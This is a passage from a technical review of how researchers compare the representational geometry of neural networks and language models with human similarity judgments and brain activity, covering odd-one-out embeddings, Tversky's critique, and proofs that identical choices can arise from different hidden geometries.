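S<sub>bc</sub> is the similarity of b and c, usually their inner product (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). T is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. For the toy layer from the first section, the similarity is 1.46 for cat and dog, 0.44 for dog and lorry, and 0.34 for cat and lorry. At a temperature of 1, the lorry is the odd one out with a probability of 59%, the cat with 21% and the dog with 19%. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities but not which item is the most likely choice. Lowering it to 0.25 raises the lorry's probability to 97%, and at very high temperatures all three probabilities approach one third.

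Avitan and Golan adjusted each model's temperature until its simulated choices were as variable as human ones. The target was 67.8% agreement, which is how often, on average, each person agreed with the majority of the others in a set of 1,000 triplets that 30 people had judged.

A single choice reveals only an order, but the softmax lets researchers infer graded similarities from how often people make each choice. If people nearly always pick the lorry, the estimated gap in similarity is large, and if they are split, it is small. This estimate can be wrong when people disagree for other reasons. Suppose half the participants always group by colour and the other half always group by kind. Their pooled choices would produce a small estimated gap, even though no participant found the decision close.

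### From choices to distances

The simplest way to build an RDM from odd-one-out choices is to count. Grootswagers, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, had 530 people make 500 choices each among 256 striped patterns. They took all the trials that included a given pair and calculated the share in which the participant picked neither of the two. Subtracting this share from 1 gives the distance:

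$$d_{ij}=1-\frac{\text{trials in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ stay together}}{\text{trials that include both } i \text{ and } j}$$

The patterns had four levels each of colour, contrast, orientation and spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are), but people's choices depended far more on spatial frequency and colour than on the other two features. The choice-derived RDM correlated at 0.57 with differences in spatial frequency and 0.50 with differences in colour, but only 0.12 with differences in contrast and 0.05 with differences in orientation.

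Counting works only if each pair appears in enough trials. Every trial contains three pairs, so the 265,000 choices gave each pair of patterns about 24 trials on average. The THINGS objects form 1.7 million pairs, so even 4.70 million choices give each pair only about eight trials on average, which is too few to estimate a proportion precisely.

Embedding methods get around this by pooling information across pairs. The best known is sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), the method of *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. It gives every object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and uses the inner product of two lists as the similarity of the two objects. The fitting procedure starts from random lists and adjusts them to minimise

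$$-\sum_{t}\log p(\text{choice in trial } t)+\lambda\sum_{i,k}x_{ik}\qquad\text{with all } x_{ik}\ge 0$$

Here x<sub>ik</sub> is object i's value on dimension k. The first term favors lists that make the observed choices probable under the softmax. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that pushes unnecessary values to zero. Even an object that people have compared with only a few others gets a full list, which predicts its similarity to every other object.

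The first THINGS analysis used 1.46 million choices and started from 90 dimensions, according to *How the mind sees the world*. The penalty left 49, many of them easy to label, such as "colourful" or "animal-related". With the full 4.70 million choices, Hebart and colleagues obtained 66. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as one that had mixed "plant-related" and "green". The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the amount of data, although Hebart and colleagues had estimated in advance that it would level off at about 67.

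The 66-dimensional embedding predicts 64% of held-out choices, compared with 33% by chance and a noise ceiling of about 68%, so it is close to the best that a single embedding for everybody could do. But when people saw the same triplet again, they repeated their own choice 86% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and people may have remembered their answer. Even so, much of the apparent noise in the pooled choices seems to consist of stable differences between people. The embedding describes an average human geometry, which may not fit any particular person well.

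To turn the embedding into an RDM, one can compute the probability that a pair stays together with every possible third object, average these probabilities, and subtract the average from 1:

$$d_{ij}=1-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k\ne i,j}p(k\text{ is odd}\mid i,j,k)$$

This is the same quantity that Grootswagers and colleagues counted, except that the model also predicts choices for triplets nobody saw. The similarity of two objects depends on which third objects are used. People nearly always pair a cat with a dog when the third object is a vehicle, but less often when it is a wolf. Averaging over a broad set of third objects gives an overall similarity. Hebart and colleagues also restricted the third objects to a single category, such as animals, to predict similarity ratings from earlier studies for pairs within that category. The larger data set improved these predictions for seven of the eight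 sets of ratings.

A later method, VICE (variational interpretable concept embeddings), keeps the softmax rule but estimates the uncertainty of each value instead of only a single best number. This gives a more principled way to decide which dimensions to keep. Avitan and Golan point out that SPoSE and VICE both predict the THINGS choices accurately, but neither can process a new picture or explain how a visual system would arrive at such dimensions. The embedding also rests on one photograph per object. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* notes that values based on a photograph of a red apple may be wrong for a green one. That study used a neural network to estimate the 66 values for other photographs of the same objects.

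In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic Dimensions*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) remove one dimension of the embedding at a time and measure how much the predicted probability of a choice changes. They treat the dimension with the largest effect as the one that drove the human decision. This method identifies which dimension most affects the embedding's prediction, but the person may have chosen for a different reason.

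Some evidence suggests that the dimensions mean something to people. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* applied SPoSE to videos of actions and found 28 dimensions. Twenty-one new participants then rated 20 of the videos on each dimension, using a scale marked with example videos instead of labels. Similarities computed from these ratings correlated at 0.78 with those from the embedding. This suggests that people can recognise the dimensions when shown examples, but it doesn't show that they use them when making similarity choices.

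### Objections to treating similarity as distance

Distances between points have properties that similarity judgments may lack. The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. It doesn't depend on what other points are present. And a direct route is never longer than a detour, a rule known as the triangle inequality:

$$d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$$

The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged the geometric view in 1977. People may judge Korea to be more similar to China than China is to Korea, which breaks the symmetry. Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead of positions in a space:

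$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

A and B are the features of the two items, and f measures how much a set of features matters. Shared features raise the similarity score, and distinctive features, which only one of the items has, lower it. If people give more weight to the distinctive features of the item they mention first (α > β), and China has more distinctive features than Korea, then "Korea is like China" gets a higher score than "China is like Korea".

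The odd-one-out task cannot reveal such an asymmetry, because people see all three items at once and are not asked whether one is like another. The task produces a symmetric RDM by design, so the RDM's symmetry is not evidence that similarity is symmetric.

Tversky also argued that similarity depends on context. In an example from Kriegeskorte and Mur, a cat and a dog might appear more similar when the set also includes a bird. Another of Tversky's examples concerns the triangle inequality. In 1977 one could say that Jamaica resembled Cuba (both are Caribbean islands) and that Cuba resembled Russia (both were communist), but Jamaica and Russia were not alike at all.

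Tversky and Itamar Gati tested the triangle inequality in 1982. Ratings alone can't refute it, because adding a large enough constant to every rating makes any set of ratings satisfy it. So they combined the inequality with another standard assumption, that distances along a straight line add up. Together, the two assumptions predict how certain dissimilarities should be ordered. When the items varied on two clearly separate features, people's judgments systematically violated this prediction.

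Robert Nosofsky's work from 1986 supplies the main geometric reply. Items keep fixed positions in a space, but people give more weight to some dimensions than to others, and the weights change with the context. In a simple version, the distance is

$$d_{ij}=\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|$$

where the weights w<sub>k</sub> add up to 1. Place Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 1) and Russia at (1, 1), with location on the first axis and politics on the second. If people comparing Jamaica with Cuba attend only to location, the distance is 0. If they attend only to politics when they compare Cuba with Russia, that distance is also 0. But Jamaica and Russia are at distance 1 whatever the weights. The three reported distances violate the triangle inequality, although each comes from an ordinary geometry that obeys it. Kriegeskorte and Mur note that weights which depend on the order of presentation can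 account for asymmetry as well.

This reply preserves the geometric view but has drawbacks. If the weights could change freely with every question, the model could fit almost any set of judgments, so it needs an independent account of how context sets the weights. The reply also means that people have no single RDM. Kriegeskorte and Mur accept this and describe an RDM pooled over contexts as a compromise between the RDMs for each context.

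Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, apply a similar idea to neural networks. They replace the ordinary inner product with

$$s_{ij\mid c}=x_i^{\mathsf T}A_c\,x_j$$

where x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> are the network's representations of two pictures after a learned adjustment, and A<sub>c</sub> is a matrix that a small added network computes from a third picture, the context. In one example the items are a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model picks the dog, leaving two vehicles. When the context is a deer, it picks the canoe, leaving two pictures with animals, and so do people. The change improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version without context, and it helped all six networks they tested. Unlike Nosofsky's weights, the matrix can stretch the space in any direction, whereas human attention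 seems limited to certain fixed dimensions.

The size of the improvement should be interpreted with some caution, because the participants never did an odd-one-out task. They saw eight pictures around a central one and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues then formed triplets by combining those two with each unchosen picture in turn, and counted the unchosen picture as the odd one out. Participants made every choice by comparing pictures with the central one, so a model that ignores the central picture lacks the information they used. Context probably matters less in the THINGS task, where the only context is the triplet itself.

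### Comparing judgments with brain activity

Mur and colleagues directly compared the two main candidates for a human geometry. They had sixteen people arrange 96 pictures of objects by similarity, and compared the average RDM from these judgments with one from fMRI scans of human inferior temporal cortex (IT), the late visual area from the human–monkey study. The two RDMs had a rank correlation of 0.39. The judgments matched IT better than the other visual areas tested, including early visual cortex, where the correlation was not significant.

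Noise accounts for part of the gap between 0.39 and 1, but probably not all of it. Individual people's RDMs correlated with each other at only about 0.28 for the scans and 0.32 for the judgments. Averaging over four scanned people and sixteen judges makes both RDMs more reliable. By a rough calculation from these figures, two identical geometries would have correlated at about 0.7 in this study. On that estimate, IT and the judgments share a good deal of structure but are clearly different.

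The differences are also systematic. The judgments add the human–nonhuman and natural–man-made divisions and follow categories more closely overall. After Mur and colleagues equalised the noise, category divisions explained 31% of the variation in individual people's judged distances and 21% of the variation in their IT distances. Agreement within categories varied. It reached 0.60 among pictures of humans, with faces and bodies together, but they found no evidence of agreement within human faces alone.

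The geometry of human inferior temporal (IT) cortex was closer to that of monkey IT than to human judgments. Mur and colleagues suggest that IT emphasises distinctions that matter to all primates, and that other brain systems add the more specifically human ones. The tasks may also explain some of the difference between human IT and the judgments. The people in the scanner were watching for a colour change in a small cross while the pictures appeared, whereas the people arranging pictures were deliberately thinking about similarity. Fifteen of the sixteen arrangers said they had grouped the pictures by meaning. The two groups were also different people, so the study cannot show how closely a person's judgments follow their own brain activity.

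In the THINGS data, Hebart and colleagues likewise found that judged similarity matched fMRI patterns mainly in higher visual areas. A model can therefore match the geometry of human judgments well and that of human IT poorly, or the reverse.

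## What these comparisons have found about models and human perception

Researchers can compute a model's RDM from the distances between the activations that items evoke in one of its layers, or they can ask the model to judge similarity and infer distances from its answers, as they do with people. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that each method needs its own assumptions. Using activations means assuming that the chosen layer and distance measure are relevant to human judgments. Using answers avoids this assumption, but the answers can change with the wording and format of the question. A model may match people closely by one method and weakly or not at all by the other. Only a match based on activations is direct evidence about the model's internal geometry, and then only for the chosen layer. A match based on answers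 is evidence about the model's behaviour and only indirect evidence about its geometry.

### Early comparisons with brains and judgments

None of the simple vision models that Kriegeskorte and colleagues tried in 2008 reproduced the category clusters of inferior temporal cortex (IT). Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, repeated the test with 37 models, ranging from hand-designed image features to a deep neural network. They computed each model's RDM from its internal features and compared it with RDMs from human fMRI and monkey cell recordings. Models that were better at sorting objects into categories were also more similar to IT and had clearer category clusters. As the paper's title indicates, the promising candidates were deep networks trained on labelled pictures.

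Comparisons with human judgments followed, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) describes several early ones. In 2017, Jozwik and colleagues compared the image-recognition networks AlexNet and VGG-16 with people's arrangements of 92 pictures. In 2018, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths compared the internal representations of five networks with people's pairwise similarity ratings for six sets of 120 images. These studies also used activations, but they covered too few networks to show why some match people better than others.

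### Training objective, data and scale

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a much larger collection of networks using the THINGS odd-one-out choices. For each triplet, they computed the cosine similarity between the network's activations for each pair of pictures. The picture left out of the most similar pair counted as the network's choice. The evaluation was zero-shot, meaning that nothing was fitted to human data. A network's score was the share of triplets on which its choice matched the human one, with a noise ceiling of about 67%. They also ran RSA on two smaller sets of pictures that people had arranged on a screen, and the main findings held there too.

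Networks that recognised objects better were barely better at matching human choices, contrary to what the 2014 results might suggest. Across all the networks, the odd-one-out score correlated at only 0.099 with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The triplet format doesn't explain this weak correlation, because ImageNet accuracy predicted scores well on another set of triplets, where the right answer depended on broad object categories instead of human choices. The results may differ from those of 2014 because the earlier models varied far more in ability, or because matching IT and matching judgments are different tests.

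Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks that differed in one respect at a time to find out what affects their scores. Scores differed substantially when networks shared an architecture but had different training objectives, and were similar when only the architecture differed, even if the networks' ImageNet accuracies were far apart. Making a network larger didn't consistently improve its score.

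The training objective also mattered among networks that learn without labels. Some use contrastive training, which makes the representations of two altered copies of a photograph similar and those of different photographs dissimilar. Two contrastive networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, matched people better than three networks with related objectives that do not contrast photographs in this way.

Training data also made a large difference. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on labelled collections larger and more varied than ImageNet, matched people substantially better than networks trained on ImageNet alone. But among the captioned-picture networks, which came from only three families, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match people less well. Agreement was good when the concept distinguishing the objects was food or animals, and poor when it was sport or royalty.

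In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) changed the objective by making the categories much broader. They took CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, and found the direction in its representation space along which ImageNet photographs vary most. Splitting the photographs at the median along this direction gives two classes. Doing the same along the next two directions gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes, each containing a wide variety of pictures. They then trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into these eight classes.

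Mehta and Bonner computed each network's RDM from its activations and compared it, by Spearman correlation, with the choice-derived RDM for the THINGS objects. They selected each network's best layer using 370 objects and scored it on the other 1,484, which avoids the best-layer problem described earlier. An eight-class network matched human judgments better than the same network trained on the usual 1,000 categories. It also scored higher than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP, although Mehta and Bonner didn't test whether those differences were statistically significant. Coarse-trained networks still matched human judgments better than the 1,000-class network when they learned from only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the set used to train the 1,000-class network.

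The labels may carry over what CLIP learned from captions. A label with eight possible values conveys at most three bits per photograph, but Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that this doesn't limit the knowledge that went into choosing the classes. So they also made eight classes by hand, from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The network trained on these classes did slightly worse than the one trained on CLIP-derived labels, but still matched judgments better than the one trained on 1,000 classes. The broad distinctions do have to be sensible, since networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values matched high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network did.

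It is less clear how much of human geometry the eight-class networks capture. Most pairs of THINGS objects come from different broad categories, such as an animal and a vehicle, so a network that separates those categories cleanly can score well without getting the finer distances right. Mehta and Bonner report that the eight-class network did better than the 1,000-class one for 82% of objects. But each object's score uses its distances to all the others, so the score for a dog depends mostly on things that aren't animals. A separate analysis within categories, like the one Kriegeskorte and colleagues did for humans and monkeys, would show whether the advantage extends to finer distinctions. Mehta and Bonner note that people can recognise far more categories than such coarse training could teach.

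### The dimensions behind a match

A single RDM correlation doesn't show which properties of the objects produced it. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for those properties by treating VGG-16 as a participant in the odd-one-out task. They recorded the activations of its next-to-last layer for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects and used the inner products between them to choose the odd one out in 20 million triplets. They then used VICE to derive one embedding from these choices and another from the human THINGS choices.

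The network's RDM in this study is technically derived from choices, but those choices are determined by the activations of one layer. The results therefore describe that layer's geometry, not how the network would respond if it could be given the task directly. The network's embedding preserved most of this geometry, capturing 84% of the variance in similarity between images.

The network's embedding had 70 dimensions and the human one 68. The similarity tables reconstructed from them correlated at 0.55, a moderate match. Some individual dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80, while others had no good counterpart. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the variance the two tables shared, so the overall match did not depend on just a few good pairs.

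Mahner and colleagues had two raters label each dimension as visual, semantic (about meaning) or mixed, without knowing which dimensions came from humans. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, whereas the network had many more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which suggests that learning from captions reduces the bias without removing it.

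Even dimensions that looked alike could differ in content. Both embeddings had a dimension that raters would call "animal-related". Animals consistently scored high on the human one, but some scored very low on the network's, where cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. Mahner and colleagues had already examined the network's dimensions with standard tools, such as generating pictures that scored as high as possible on a dimension, and the results seemed to confirm the labels. The mismatches appeared only when they compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones.

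They also removed one dimension at a time, as E and colleagues did, to see which dimensions drove individual choices. On a sizeable share of triplets, the network and people chose the same object, but a visual dimension mattered most for the network and a semantic one for people. Their agreement on choices therefore overstated how similar their representations were.

### Models that can answer questions

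There is good evidence that the geometry of language models' representations has a lot in common with human perception, even though the models learn by predicting the next word of a text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the internal representations that language models form while inferring which concept a text describes. These representations predicted human similarity judgments and aligned closely with brain activity.

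*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews many results of this kind. In one, Schnaus and colleagues matched a language model's representations with a vision model's by comparing only the distances within each. Their method used no examples of words paired with pictures, yet it labeled 51% of pictures correctly in a standard ten-category test, where guessing would get 10%. Systems trained separately on text and on pictures must therefore share a good deal of geometry. Ramidi and Scharp caution that this shared structure need not be universal. It could partly come from the training algorithms, or from people having produced all the data under human conditions.

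In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the odd-one-out task with the THINGS objects and collected about as many choices from each as Hebart and colleagues had from people. GPT-3.5, a language model, received descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. Newer models have since replaced both. Du and colleagues fitted an embedding to each model's choices with SPoSE, the method that produced the 66 human dimensions, and kept 66 dimensions for each model.

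Many of the models' dimensions resembled human ones, such as those for animals, food and vehicles. A simple classifier that used only the embedding assigned objects to the correct one of 18 categories 83% of the time for GPT-3.5, 78% for Gemini and 87% for the human embedding. The model embeddings also corresponded to fMRI patterns in brain regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or places.

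Most of the dimensions that only people had described appearance, such as white, red, black, tubular and spherical. The models had extra dimensions for kinds of things, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock, although Gemini also had some dimensions for shape and colour. This is roughly the reverse of what Mahner and colleagues found for VGG-16, whose geometry gave more weight to appearance and less to meaning than people do.

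Du and colleagues report that similarities predicted by the embeddings correlated with measured ones at 0.71 for GPT-3.5, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people. Each correlation compares an embedding with choices made by the same system, so it measures how well the embedding summarises that system, not how closely it matches people.

Du and colleagues' smaller analysis of 48 objects is more informative for comparing model choices with activations. For two models with publicly accessible activations, they computed similarities both from each model's choices and from cosine distances between its activations. The table gives the correlations.

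| | Choices with human similarities | Activations with human similarities | Choices with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B (text and images) | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Llama looks about equally human-like whether it is judged by its choices or its activations. Qwen2-VL looks far more human-like when judged by its choices, which match human similarities much better than they match the model's own activations. With a closed model such as GPT-3.5, researchers have only the choices, so they can't tell which of these two cases applies. The brain results likewise show that the models' choices reflect structure also found in the brain, but not that the models' activations have that structure.

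### A space of rocks

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a geometry taken from a model's answers can be useful in a theory of human behaviour. They used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. For CLIP and ResNet-50, a plain image classifier, the researchers computed distances from activations instead.

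Sanders and colleagues then placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space for each model. They used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items so that the distances between them follow the order of their measured dissimilarities. An earlier study had produced a similar space from human ratings, with dimensions such as lightness, grain size and shininess. Sanders and colleagues rotated, shifted and stretched each model's space to fit the human one as closely as possible, then correlated the two along each dimension. The stretching makes a good match easier to achieve than in an ordinary RDM correlation.

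They also used each space to predict how people learning to classify rocks had assigned 120 pictures to 10 categories. The prediction came from Nosofsky's exemplar model, in which people classify a new item by its similarity to remembered examples. Leaving aside a small allowance for guessing, the probability of putting rock i in category J is

$$P(J\mid i)=\frac{\left(\sum_{j\in J}e^{-c\,d_{ij}}\right)^{\gamma}}{\sum_K\left(\sum_{k\in K}e^{-c\,d_{ik}}\right)^{\gamma}}$$

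where d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between two rocks in the space, c controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and γ controls how strongly people favour the most similar category. The basic version has only three adjustable numbers, so its success depends heavily on the space. An extended version adds five dimensions rated by people and a weight for every dimension.

| Source of the space | Route | Average correlation with human dimensions | Variance explained (basic) | Variance explained (extended) |
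|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | ratings | – | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | ratings | 0.75 | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | ratings | 0.72 | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | ratings | 0.76 | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ratings | 0.69 | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP | activations | 0.65 | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | activations | 0.54 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

In the basic version, the space from GPT-4o predicted human classification better than the space from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings act as a less noisy version of human ones. This is plausible because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, but it also means the model may have outperformed a sparse set of ratings rather than human judgment as such. In the extended version, the advantage nearly disappears.

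The two measures of success rank the models differently. Qwen2.5-VL matched the dimensions of human judgment best on average, partly because it did well on red–green hue, where GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.32. But Qwen2.5-VL's space predicted people's classifications much less well than GPT-4o's did.

The gap between the vision-language models and the other two networks is also hard to interpret, because the models differ in how their similarities were obtained as well as in training. One possible explanation, from Sanders and colleagues, is that a model that sees two rocks together can compare them directly, while CLIP and ResNet-50 process each rock alone. Du and colleagues found that changing only how similarities were obtained changed Qwen2-VL's match with people from 0.42 to 0.70. Separating the two effects for rocks would require RDMs from the vision-language models' activations.

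### More accurate but less human

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with people on four tasks that involve visual grouping. They compared only responses and computed no RDMs. For 15 image networks, they read the responses off the activations, sometimes with a small fitted classifier. The other 30 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered in text.

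In the most informative task, models and ten people named objects from 80 black silhouettes, choosing among 16 options. The people were right 72% of the time, and 34 of the models did better. Athreya and Malladi then asked whether each model failed on the same pictures as people did. Simple agreement can't answer this. If a model and a person are each right 72% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on about 60% of the pictures. The error-consistency score κ removes this chance agreement:

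$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c<sub>obs</sub> is how often the model and the people are right or wrong together, and c<sub>exp</sub> is how often that would happen by chance given their accuracies. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489, which served as the ceiling. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four reached it. SigLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, was right 84% of the time but had a κ of 0.365, while CLIP was right 75% of the time and had a κ of 0.453. Across all the models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38.

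A model's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether it errs where people do. But the 30 models below the ceiling may still resemble people. Their median κ was about 0.38, or 78% of the ceiling. When Athreya and Malladi scored each person against the other nine, the values ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, so a typical model in this group resembled the panel about as much as some of its less typical members did. With only 80 silhouettes, small differences between models also mean little.

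Models that looked human-like on one task often did not on another. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Among the image networks, DINOv2 matched people best when the task was to find the odd colour out, but was unremarkable on the THINGS objects, where CLIP was best. A claim that a model perceives as people do should therefore specify the task.

The results for THINGS objects also conflict with those of Du and colleagues. Qwen2-VL 7B agreed with the human odd-one-out choice on only 32% of 500 triplets, no better than guessing, although Du and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.70 with human similarities from the same model's choices. This may be partly because averaging over many triplets reveals a weak preference that is hard to see in single answers. The question format probably matters too. Athreya and Malladi put three numbered pictures into one image and asked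 for a number, and several of the smaller models gave nearly the same number every time. Low agreement of this kind may reflect how a model handles numbered options more than how it represents the objects.

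## Why the same choices can come from different geometries

Du and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL's choices matched human similarities much better than they matched the model's own activations. A gap like this can arise even with perfect measurements, for two reasons. First, an odd-one-out choice shows only which of three pairs is the closest. Second, a model may transform its internal representation before comparing the items, so its choices need not follow its internal distances.

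### Identical choices from geometries A and B

Suppose a system does the odd-one-out task by finding the closest pair and picking the remaining item. The four items in geometries A and B form four triplets:

| Triplet | Distances in A | Distances in B | Odd one out in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | ab 1, ac 5, bc 5 | ab 4, ac 5, bc 5 | c |
| a, b, d | ab 1, ad 5, bd 5 | ab 4, ad 5, bd 5 | d |
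| a, c, d | cd 4, ac 5, ad 5 | cd 1, ac 5, ad 5 | a |
| b, c, d | cd 4, bc 5, bd 5 | cd 1, bc 5, bd 5 | b |

The two systems agree on every possible triplet, although their RDMs correlate at only 0.30. The correlation could be even lower, because the choices stay the same for any values of ab and cd below 5. If ab were 1 and cd were 4.99 in one geometry, and these values were swapped in the other, the RDMs would correlate at about −0.2.

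Single choices can't separate the two geometries, but choice frequencies can. Under the softmax rule, with similarity equal to minus the distance and a temperature of 1, the probability of picking c from a, b and c is

$$\text{A: }\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+2e^{-5}}\approx 0.96\qquad\qquad\text{B: }\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+2e^{-5}}\approx 0.58$$

If shown this triplet twenty times, a person with geometry A would pick c about 19 times, and a person with geometry B would pick it about 12 times. We could tell the geometries apart without knowing the temperature because, at any temperature, a system with geometry A is more consistent about a, b and c than about a, c and d, while the reverse is true for geometry B.

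But this only works if the answers vary. At a temperature of 0.1, both systems pick c more than 99.9% of the time. A network without noise always gives the same answer to the same input, and a score that counts matching choices doesn't measure how close each decision was.

### What a readout can undo

So far, the system has made its choices directly from these distances. A network usually has further layers between an internal representation and the answer. The simplest case is a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁ to give the hidden representation h, and the second multiplies h by W₂ to give the output.

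Take any invertible matrix G, replace W₁ with GW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. The output does not change for any input, because G⁻¹ cancels G:

$$(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)\,x=W_2W_1\,x$$

But the hidden representation is now Gh instead of h, so the squared distance between two items becomes

$$\lVert Gh_i-Gh_j\rVert^2=(h_i-h_j)^{\mathsf T}\,G^{\mathsf T}G\,(h_i-h_j)$$

Unless G only rotates, reflects or uniformly enlarges the space, this can change the relative sizes of the distances.

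Suppose the hidden layer has geometry A and the second layer copies it to the output. If we apply a stretch G that turns the hidden layer's geometry into B, and change the second layer so that it reverses the stretch, the outputs still have geometry A. If the network chooses by comparing its outputs, both versions pick c from a, b and c 96% of the time. Their choice frequencies are identical on every triplet and at every temperature, so no amount of behavioural data could distinguish them.

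A readout can also ignore part of the hidden layer. Suppose we add a fourth hidden unit to geometry A that outputs 10 for a and c and 0 for b and d, but has no connection to the output. The closest pairs change from ab and cd to ac and bd, and the new RDM correlates at −0.27 with the old one, but the choices stay the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that two representations can serve a task equally well if both keep the information relevant to it, even if they discard different irrelevant information.

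### When a task fixes the hidden geometry

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every combination of W₁ and W₂ that solves a given task as well as possible in a two-layer linear network. These solutions allow almost any hidden geometry. In one example, they found weights that correctly linked items to their places in a hierarchy while the hidden representations of the items formed the shape of an elephant.

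They then asked which further requirements would rule out such arrangements. One candidate is robustness to noise in the input. If random noise with variance σ² disturbs every input, the expected error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

where the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries. Only the product W₂W₁ appears in this formula. Since G leaves the product unchanged, input noise cannot favour one of these hidden geometries over another. The same goes for generalisation error, the error on new data, which also depends only on the product. A network that copes well with blurry or unfamiliar pictures need not have a hidden geometry that reflects its task.

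Noise in the weights themselves has a different effect. With suitably scaled noise and P training items, whose inputs form the columns of X, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2\right)+\text{constant}$$

The first term is the total hidden activity, which amplifies noise in the second layer's weights. The second is the size of those weights, which amplify noise from the first layer. Shrinking the hidden activity requires larger second-layer weights, so the two terms have to be balanced. Braun and colleagues prove that all networks with the best balance have the same hidden geometry.

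We can work this out for the four items by giving each its own input unit and requiring the outputs to have geometry A. The table shows the sum in brackets for each hidden geometry at its best overall scale.

| Hidden geometry | ab | cd | Other four distances | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 24.5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 58.4 |
| Most robust | 1.19 | 2.38 | 2.23 | 20.0 |

The RDM of the most robust geometry correlates at 0.93 with A's and −0.08 with B's, using the original distances for A and B, before rescaling. Robustness therefore makes the hidden geometry much more like the output geometry, but not identical to it. In the hidden layer, c and d are slightly further apart than a and c, so someone who predicted choices directly from the hidden distances would get the triplet a, c and d wrong.

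Requiring the smallest possible weights also fixes the geometry, but the result is usually different unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and each have a geometry fixed by a sensible principle, yet have RDMs that match imperfectly.

### From linear to nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks can also make the same choices from different representations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden representations of 1,024 training pictures together resembled two elephants. The network still gave every training picture the same label as before.

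Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied changes to a network that leave its output the same for every possible input. In networks with one hidden layer, the changes they catalogued affect the hidden representation only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units. The unconnected fourth unit above is an example of an added unit.

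For a common class of networks, Theiss and colleagues prove that these operations can bring the correlation between a network's similarity table and any other table as close as we like to 1 or −1. The inputs must be sufficiently independent of one another, which is typical when there are fewer pictures than pixels. Adding one fewer unit than there are pairs of items guarantees the full range. That is 4,185 extra units for 92 pictures but about 1.7 million for the 1,854 THINGS objects, so realistic networks may have much less freedom on large sets of items.

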